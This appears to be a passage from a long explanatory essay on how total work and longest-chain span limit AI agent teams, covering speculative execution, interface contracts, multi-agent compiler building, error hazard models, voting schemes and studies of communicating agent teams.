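Yu and colleagues estimate that the system breaks even when it accepts about 20% of guesses. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a line fitted to four versions of the small model. At the actual acceptance rate of 42%, the line predicts that runs take about 90% as long as without guessing, but in the same set of tests they took 58% as long.

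Checking every call limits how much time guessing can save. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks fewer calls. A small model guesses several steps ahead, and if the large model's next call matches the first guess, the agent accepts the rest of the sequence. On a test with simulated telecom customers, this took 18.59% less time than working one step at a time, with the same accuracy. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, it took 44.9% less time but completed slightly fewer tasks. Accepting only one guessed step per check had already achieved most of the AppWorld saving, and the longer sequences reduced the time by a further 7.7%.

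### Agreeing on an interface first

Guessing works poorly for writing code. Yu and colleagues' system never runs edits that the small model proposes, because the right text depends on what the main agent has read. Agents can instead write dependent parts of a program at the same time if they first agree on the interface between those parts, such as function names, the data the functions accept and the results they return.

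The web application already relies on this. Its front end shows records from the database, but an agent can start on the front end as soon as the design is ready, because the design fixes the format of the records. Until the database exists, the agent can test the front end with made-up records in that format. Without an agreed format, the interface code might have to wait for the database, and the front end might have to wait for the interface code. The longest chain would then be design, database, interface, front end, integration and testing, and it would take 21 hours instead of 14. Mathematicians similarly build on the statement of a theorem before anyone has proved it.

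The agreed format may turn out to be wrong, for example because a customer can have several addresses and the design allows only one. Agents may not notice until integration ends at hour 10. If repairing the front end then takes 3 hours and a second integration takes 2, the project finishes at hour 19, still 2 hours earlier than if each part had waited. If the front end needs a complete rewrite, the rewrite and second integration take 8 hours and the project finishes at hour 22. If a mistake requiring a complete rewrite has probability q, the expected finishing time is 14 + 8q hours, so agreeing first saves time on average if q is below 7/8.

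The extra work can be larger than the delay suggests. When several agents have built on the same wrong format, they can repair their parts in parallel, but each repair adds agent-hours.

The agents could reduce the risk by sending one real record from the database to the screen before writing the rest. Suppose the format is wrong 40% of the time and a mistake found at integration adds 8 hours. The expected finishing time is then 17.2 hours. If this early test takes half an hour and catches three quarters of the mistakes, and each mistake it catches takes an hour to fix, the expected time falls to 14.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 15.6 hours.

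There is little direct evidence of how much time this saves agents. The closest measurement is the 24% drop in SquidAgent's output without shared conventions, and that test included documents as well as programs.

### Changing how progress is checked

Sometimes agents wait for one another because of how they test their work. Carlini's 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler in Rust that had to be able to compile the Linux kernel. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

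The agents had no orchestrator. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. Carlini also specified in advance an intermediate form between the original C and the processor's instructions, which served as a fixed interface. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

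At first this worked well, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, a single large program. Every agent ran into the same fault, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs, so 16 agents were no better than one.

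Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler the team could trust. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and test again until it had narrowed down the fault. Each agent tested different files, so the agents found different faults and could fix them at the same time.

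Suppose, as a simplified example, that ten files each trigger a different fault and the kernel always crashes at the earliest one. If all 16 agents compile every file with the new compiler, they all find the same fault, and the team needs ten rounds to find all ten. If each agent instead uses the new compiler on only a random tenth of the files, the team finds about six different faults in the first round on average. Each agent needs several builds to trace its fault to one file, but the agents do this in parallel.

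Testing files separately missed some faults, because certain pairs of files worked when the new compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both. The agents had to search for these pairs afterward.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, even when GCC's optimizations were turned off. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but could not fully fix several of the compiler's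 remaining limitations.

Carlini did not time the kernel work with and without the new test, or compare it with a single agent's work, so the speedup is unknown. The method also requires a trusted program that does the same job, and parts that can be swapped between the two versions. Teams replacing an old system often have both, but a team building something new may have no reference program and then has to find other ways to test its parts separately.

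## Does total effort or the longest chain limit what an agent can complete?

A team that finishes on time may still have the wrong answer. Whether work or span limits success depends mainly on whether agents notice and repair their mistakes. If they don't, and each mistake ruins the result, only the total number of steps matters. If they do, even a very long chain can succeed, though the repairs take time.

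### Unnoticed errors

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent and go unnoticed. If every step has to be right, the task succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

This holds whether the steps run one after another or all at once. A team that splits the task finishes sooner but fails just as often, so in this model total work, rather than the longest chain, limits what an agent can complete.

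The shape of the graph matters when part of the result is useful by itself. Call a step clean if it and every step it depends on, directly or indirectly, are right. In a chain, step i is clean with probability 0.99^i, because it inherits any error from the steps before it. The average share of clean steps in a chain of n is

0.99 × (1 − 0.99^n)/(0.01n).

| Arrangement | Span | Chance that all 100 steps are right | Average share of clean steps |
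|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 100 | 100 | 37% | 63% |
| Ten separate chains of 10 | 10 | 37% | 95% |
| 100 separate steps | 1 | 37% | 99% |

An error in the first step of the long chain spoils all 99 steps after it. In a chain of ten, it spoils nine.

The chance that a result is correct depends on how many earlier steps feed into it, which can be far more than the length of its longest chain. Adding 64 numbers in a tree takes 63 additions, but the longest chain has only 6, so the sum can be done faster than a running total. The final total still depends on all 63 additions, so if each is right 99% of the time, the total is right about 53% of the time, the same as with a running total.

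### Checks and retries

Suppose a check follows each step, catches nine errors out of ten, and never rejects a correct step. If the agent repeats each step until it passes, an error gets through about once in 1,000 steps, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. The agent repeats less than 1% of the steps.

Finding an error late creates much more work. As *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) points out, one wrong action can invalidate every later state, so the agent has to find where the error began, go back to that point and redo everything after it. The table shows the effect on a chain of 100 steps if a perfect check runs at regular intervals and the agent repeats every step since the last check whenever it finds an error.

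| Steps between checks | Expected number of steps to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 50 | 165 |
| 100 | 273 |

Every repeated step in a single chain delays the result. With ten separate chains of ten steps, each run by its own agent and checked at the end, the total effort is again about 111 steps. The expected finishing time is 17 steps, compared with 10 if nothing goes wrong, because at least one chain usually needs a second attempt.

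Slack can absorb some retries. Suppose four agents build the 14-hour web application and one step fails its check and has to be redone in full. Redoing the interface or the tests doesn't delay the project. Redoing the database takes 4 hours but delays the project by only 2, while redoing the front end takes 6 hours and delays it by all 6.

### Ord's half-life

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and estimated how long people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls on longer tasks: an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for every minute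 a person would need. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

The formula predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. It also predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

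Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. But the formula gives the same success rate whether the subtasks run one after another or side by side. It uses the total minutes for all the subtasks, so on this reading work is the limit.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%. Ord's essay predicts 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles, instead of squaring it. People may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or the data may mix people of different ability.

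Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard falls during a task if k is less than 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for most, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, doubling a task's length from the 50% horizon reduces success to 35%, instead of the 25% expected under a constant hazard. But the 99% horizon is then less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a seventieth under a constant hazard. The curve that METR uses fits slightly better still, and its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the one from Ord's preferred curve. So nobody can tell from these data how long a task an agent can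 do with 99% reliability.

### Evidence from repeated runs

The falling hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 56% at 2 hours, 41% at 4 hours and 29% at 8 hours. With a single constant hazard, a 56% success rate at 2 hours would fall to 31% at 4 hours and 10% at 8 hours. The decline is slower in the mixed case only because most successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks, those with the 10-hour half-life.

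*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that no horizon curve of either usual shape, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can give more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. For example, if a single run succeeds on 4-hour tasks 41% of the time, two runs of a 2-hour task both succeed 41% of the time. In general, the longer task is 2^(1/k) times the length of the shorter one, so the ratio is below 2 when the hazard rises (k > 1).

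Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five of the strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, only three of the five strong models with enough data gave the same result, and none of ten models did when Zhao limited the analysis to tasks that people had actually been timed on.

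The method assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also suggests that k may be above 1 because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same task at several lengths.

Whether splitting a task helps depends partly on whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, and two fresh agents could instead do half each, one after the other, with no loss at the handover.

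| Hazard within the task | k | One agent | Two fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 50% | 40% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 71% |

The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among agents is always worse than letting one agent retry. Its premise is that an agent's failure rate starts high and falls as the agent works, so each new agent would start again at the high rate. Zhao's results remove the main evidence for that premise.

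### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) observed individual steps directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge.

Five of the seven models in the first test were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If each step is right with probability p, an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s, so a constant accuracy of 99% would have allowed 69 turns at a 50% success rate. Instead, accuracy fell from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted an addition as correct if it was right given the model's previous total.

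To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models stayed almost perfect with an error-free history but were still affected by a faulty one. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

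Self-conditioning in effect adds dependencies that the task itself does not have. If one agent works through ten separate chains in a single context, an error in the first chain can make errors in the other nine more likely. Giving each chain to a subagent with its own context avoids this.

Reasoning models can also carry out many more steps in one turn. Among 2025 models, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 was equally accurate on every addition, it made about one error per 9,750 additions. These figures measure work more than span, because a sum can be regrouped into a tree.

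Self-conditioning is harder to show in realistic tasks, where judging whether a step was right is partly subjective. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), found that the model did not lose count when it wrote the counter out, whereas earlier work had found errors in an unwritten count of rounds. Keeping a written record may therefore prevent some of these errors.

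Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found that accuracy fell during a run, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, so some of this drop may come from earlier errors carrying forward rather than from more frequent new ones. One of Mittal's tasks, run at several lengths, has the agent follow a hidden chain in which each stop reveals the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67% of the time with 8 stops and 27% with 16, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% to 13%. If the chance of failing at each stop had stayed constant, the success rates with 16 stops would have been 45% and 76%, so that chance seems to have risen in the longer chain. However, all nine models in the study are well behind current ones.

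### A chain of a million steps

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution by themselves fail once there are more than a few disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a version of the puzzle are consistent with a buildup of small random errors, not a breakdown in reasoning.

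Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate call for each move:

1. The model receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position.
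2. The system requests at least three answers in parallel and discards any that are too long or badly formatted.
3. It requests further answers until one has k more votes than any other, where k was 3. That answer becomes the input for the next move.

If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, requiring a lead of one vote, which amounts to no voting, would leave almost no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

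The required vote lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Total effort for s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, while the time grows in proportion to s, because the votes on a move can run in parallel. Voting roughly triples the work but adds little to the span, except when a move needs extra rounds of voting and everything after it has to wait, as with one move that took 18 rounds.

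A theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), describes the run as an example of cross-checking that keeps the error rate near zero at any depth, though it notes that the run matches its model only loosely. The run shows that a long chain does not prevent success when errors are rare, independent and easy to outvote. The task was also favorable because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and a short program could have produced the solution. The chain itself was a result of the method. Each move in the standard solution can be worked out from its position in the sequence alone, so a million agents could in principle have worked out one move each at the same time.

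### Steps that fail every time

Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step and its wrong answers all agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that rate.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces trade places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the largest versions they tested had only a few hundred. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move.

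The method first asks for several independent answers and accepts the move if all agree. If they differ, the model writes out sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before. This can reveal when a move leads to trouble later. The system then chooses the current move by a vote across these sequences.

| Size n | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
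|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These are o4-mini's success rates. The method that works so well on a million moves failed on a chain of 195, so the hardest step set the limit here, rather than work or span. Lookahead slows down disputed moves, because the model has to write eight moves to settle one, but most moves don't need it. It also can't help when all the first answers agree on a wrong move. A second model might help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves.

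### What one agent can hold

An agent working alone also has to fit the whole task into its context, the text it can take in at once. If the limit is a million tokens and each step adds 2,000, the context is full after 500 steps, whether they form a chain or could have run in parallel. If subagents do the steps and each returns a 2,000-token report, the orchestrator has room for nearly 500 reports, each covering hundreds of steps. A crowded context can also make an agent less accurate long before it reaches the limit. In the lookup test, for example, a model reading 100,000 words at once did worse than workers reading 2,000 each. The makers of the coding tool Cursor believe that their swarm of agents gains more from smaller contexts than from parallelism.

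An agent can split its context without working in parallel. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that divides a long everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks, each with its own goal. Each subtask passes on only a short answer. This design is meant to keep the agent from becoming overloaded, drifting from the goal or losing track of its progress.

How well this works depends on how much information has to pass from one part to the next. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next part needs only the positions of 20 disks and the last move. In the test with running totals, it needs only the latest total, and Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model fewer of its earlier turns improved its accuracy. But Mittal found that shortening the history lowered success. With the full history, an agent that succeeded half the time would have succeeded about 39% of the time on a task twice as long,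 compared with 33% with a shortened history. Mittal attributes the drop to the loss of earlier reasoning that the agent still needed.

The smallest context is not always the best. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, GPT-5.2 did better on the larger Checkers puzzles when it could make several moves per call than when it made one move per call. Starting from an easy move seemed to help it with the hard ones that followed.

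### Hours of one person's time

METR's horizon measures a task by the time one person needs. Because that person does every step, this time equals the task's work, but it doesn't measure the span. A chain of 100 one-hour steps and a set of 100 separate one-hour jobs both count as 100 hours, yet 100 people could finish the separate jobs in one hour, while any team would need at least 100 hours for the chain.

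Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can separate total effort from the longest chain. A t-AGI outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI, for example, would have to beat experts at writing short articles or sitting exams. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together for time t.

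By the Work Law and the Span Law, n people can finish a task in time t only if

T1 ≤ nt and T∞ ≤ t.

Adding people raises the limit on work without raising the limit on span. The three groups in the table all have 100 person-hours but can't all complete the same tasks.

| Group | Chain of 100 hours | 100 separate one-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 100 hours | Yes | Yes |
| 10 people for 10 hours | No | Yes |
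| 100 people for 1 hour | No | Yes |

t-AGI limits the time of only one person, so the same limit applies to both work and span, and the definition can't separate them. METR's horizon has the same problem. (t,n)-AGI separates them by setting the time and the number of people independently. Both definitions limit the people's time and not the AI's, so a system could qualify even if it took longer than the experts. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as roughly a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

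Ngo expects a one-year AGI to beat people at almost everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer than a year, but Ngo thinks they almost always break down into subtasks that don't need the full context. This may be true once someone has found the right subtasks, but in mathematics finding them is often the hard part.

In the discussion below Ngo's post, a commenter compared two tasks that would each take a person about a month. One was summarizing a 10,000-page book, which the commenter thought AI might soon manage, partly because the work can be done in parallel. The other was research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The commenter had spent a month or two on such a project and built up connected ideas about how the device behaved, and could then judge almost any proposed change immediately. Ngo replied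 that an expert with a month to summarize the book would also build up connected ideas about it, so AI would take much longer to match a summary of that quality.

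## When does running more instances give better results?

Several agents can divide a task, repeat it or search together. When they divide it, each does a different part, which mostly saves time. When they repeat it, each tries the whole task independently, sharing nothing, and someone then chooses one result. Repeating the task raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. When they search together, they also work on the whole task, but they share what they find, so one agent can continue from another's discovery.

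### Independent attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts raise the chance to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Repetition multiplies the work and leaves the span unchanged. Ten attempts at the web application are ten copies of its dependency graph side by side, so the work rises from 24 hours to 240 while the longest chain still takes 14 hours. With one agent on each copy, all ten finish after 24 hours, no sooner than a lone agent would. (The parallelism of the combined graph is ten times as high, but only because there is ten times as much work.)

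Running the attempts at once saves time compared with retrying. Suppose one agent builds the application, checks whether it works and starts again if it doesn't, up to ten times. With p = 0.2, it has an 89% chance of success and makes about 4.5 attempts on average, which take 107 hours. Ten agents working at once have the same chance of success after 24 hours, but they use 240 agent-hours instead of 107.

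Someone also has to be able to recognize a success. Otherwise, choosing one of the ten results at random gives a good one only 20% of the time. An imperfect test helps up to a point. Suppose it passes every good result but also one in ten bad ones. A user who makes ten attempts and chooses at random among the results that pass gets a good one 69% of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 71%, because two in seven results that pass are bad.

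The attempts must not all fail on the same tasks, either. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest, its average is again 20%, but ten attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks. Figures in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) show this effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. A single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time. Two attempts solved 62.4% of the tasks, but would have solved 77.5% if every task had been equally hard.

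Each further attempt adds less than the one before. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts, one more raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k. Suppose an agent-hour costs $20, so that a 24-hour attempt costs $480, and a working application is worth $10,000. With p = 0.2, the seventh attempt adds 5.2 percentage points, worth $524, and the eighth adds 4.2, worth $419, which is less than it costs, so expected profit is highest with seven attempts.

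### Agents that share what they find

Park and colleagues mainly studied whether agents do better when they share their discoveries. In their teams, identical agents work on the same task in a shared file system, without roles or an orchestrator. Each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. It then posts results, failures and evidence to a shared log. Under the instructions, an agent may adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and should keep one meaningful variation of its own.

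The largest experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. Newer models do well on it, but Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because its low scores left room for a team to improve. Each of the 25 games has 6 to 10 levels. Every agent, alone or in a team, had the benchmark's normal limit on actions. The researchers ran 64 single agents on each game, and 20 teams of each size.

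Teams of three communicating agents solved a game in 4.6% of runs, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved it in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching a team of three took 13 independent agents, and matching a team of five took 33. The paper's abstract gives the approximate rule that k communicating agents match 4k independent ones.

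The rule is less firm than it sounds, because 21 of the 25 games went unsolved. The table shows the other four. Its third column applies the paper's formula to the single-agent results. Averaging those values over all 25 games gives the reported match of about 8%.

| Game | Single agents that solved it | 33 independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 of 64 | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 of 64 | 0% | 65% |
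| AR25 | 1 of 64 | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 of 64 | 52% | 15% |

More than half of the pool's average comes from AR25 and SB26, each solved by only one of the 64 independent agents. If two agents had solved each game, 21 independent agents would have matched the team instead of 33. If none had, no pool of any size could have matched it. The exact multiplier is therefore uncertain, and so is the paper's suggestion that it grows with team size. LP85 is much stronger evidence that sharing helps, since teams solved it in 13 of 20 attempts and single agents never did.

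The gain also comes from more than having extra agents to choose from. On a measure of how few actions a player needs compared with people, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents (8.8%). By the end, teams had used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the larger pools of independent agents that matched the teams' results used 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams.

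### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues also tested longer searches in which agents could check a numerical score as often as they liked. In one, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces made of squares into as small a rectangle as possible. Among 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents, each working for three hours, the best scored 0.945. The best of 60 single agents, which together used as many agent-hours as the teams, scored 0.883, and the best earlier result was 0.894.

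The winning program came from a series of exchanges. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version ran slowly and the score barely changed for half an hour. A second agent read the message, wrote its own faster version without looking at the first one's code, and raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls.

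These figures compare only the best run of each kind, so they don't show how well a team usually does. When Park and colleagues also gave agents up to 72 hours, the better of two teams of four scored 0.922 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.893 for the best of 12 single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.910 and 0.891. Neither pair of teams matched the best three-hour run despite having far more time, probably because two teams have fewer chances of a lucky result than twenty.

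In the other search, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Late in the run, one agent's version was 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970, so it would have lost as an independent attempt. Instead, that agent combined its own idea with a teammate's and reached 1,959 bytes, and another agent saved the last two bytes by reordering.

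### Why sharing can shorten a search

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements, each building on the one before, and X_ij is the time agent i would take to find improvement j. The finishing times are

T_independent = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_sharing = Σ_j min_i X_ij.

An independent agent has to find the whole sequence by itself. When agents share their findings, they all move to the next stage as soon as one of them solves the current one, and a different agent can be first at each stage.

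Suppose a task requires ten improvements, one after another, and an agent takes an hour on average to find each one, with the same chance of success at every moment. One agent needs 10 hours on average. If four agents work independently, the first to finish needs about 7 hours. Four agents that share each improvement as soon as one finds it need 2.5 hours, because they shorten every stage by searching in parallel. Extra agents shorten only the search, however. If each stage consists of half an hour of search on average and half an hour of building and testing, the sharing team needs 6.25 hours.

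If the task has one stage, the two formulas are the same and sharing doesn't help. Sharing can also do harm, because agents that copy one another search less widely. If the four agents behave like two, the ten stages take 5 hours instead of 2.5, and the chance of success on a single-stage task falls from 1 − (1 − p)^4 to 1 − (1 − p)^2.

Independent agents did better than teams when budgets were small. They led on ARC-AGI-3 until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and in the digit task for about the first hour. Teams also did worse when five agents had to share the number of actions normally given to one. On two games, they scored below a single agent with the same total.

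The other was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't measure whether they are getting closer to a solution. Teams of two succeeded on 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for two independent attempts. The gap is small and is based on two team runs per task. The comparison also favors the independent agents, because it counts a success if either result passes a final test that the agents never see. A user without such a test would have to pick one of the two results and would sometimes pick the wrong one.

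### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested whether a team of agents beats a single agent when both have the same total budget. Its first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organizing agents and a benchmark. A Google Research article with the same title presents this version as challenging the assumption that more agents are better. A 2026 revision added two benchmarks and covers 260 configurations.

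The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In the second, the agents debate as equals. The third is a hybrid of these two. In the fourth, called "independent", agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. Because this kind of team never selects the best attempt, its poor results don't count against the formula for independent attempts.

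| Benchmark | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

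On the financial tasks, one subagent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. Success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. PlanCraft's steps depend on one another. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

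Dividing the token budget among agents also hurts performance. Each trial had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, which allowed about 670 tokens per turn, while hybrid teams averaged 44.3 turns, which allowed about 110. This may explain much of the contrast with the results of Park and colleagues, who gave every agent a full budget and also saw teams fail when five agents had to share one. In some of the tests on team size, adding agents helped up to a point. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents.

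The single agent's starting score also mattered. When one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, a team rarely improved on it. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark added in the revision, and the effect of the starting score held up better under statistical checks than the study's other findings. A low starting score isn't enough, though, because teams gained little on web research and command-line work despite low starting scores. The effect of the starting score is also hard to separate from the effect of sequential steps, since PlanCraft has both a long chain of steps and a high starting score.

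The formula in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* predicts success only moderately well. The paper's first version reported an R² of 0.513, where 1 would mean that the formula accounts for all the variation in success. With six benchmarks, R² is 0.373 on configurations left out of the fit. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full formula picks the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time on benchmarks included in the fit, compared with 20% for a random guess, but it is much worse at predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

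### Finishing many steps or finding the best one

Whether a larger team helps also depends on what counts as success. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents that search for a good training recipe, the settings and methods used to train a model. Each step in the task graph tries a variation on an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. Chai fitted the pattern of branches and combinations to two real recipe searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator.

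The simulation scores a run in two ways. Coverage is the share of all steps that the agents finish, and the best score is the highest value among the finished steps. The two can favor different teams because of three assumptions about depth:

- The number of steps peaks 28% of the way down the graph.
- A step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step.
- About five variations in six improve on their parent near the top, but only about one in three does so in the deepest layer.

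A large team improves coverage, which counts every finished step equally. With typical values, about half of the steps lie in the top six layers, where they take little time. If the first step takes one unit of time, the whole graph contains roughly 3,000 units of work and its longest chain takes about 94. The parallelism is therefore a little over 30, so a large team can stay busy for most of the run.

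The best recipe usually lies much deeper. In the real language-model search, it was 94% of the way down. Reaching that depth takes a chain of at least 16 steps and about 84 units of time, which is less than 3% of the work in the graph. Steps that combine several recipes also need their other parents finished. Extra agents can't shorten this chain, but nobody knows in advance which chain leads to the best recipe, so they help by trying several variations at each layer and continuing from the most promising.

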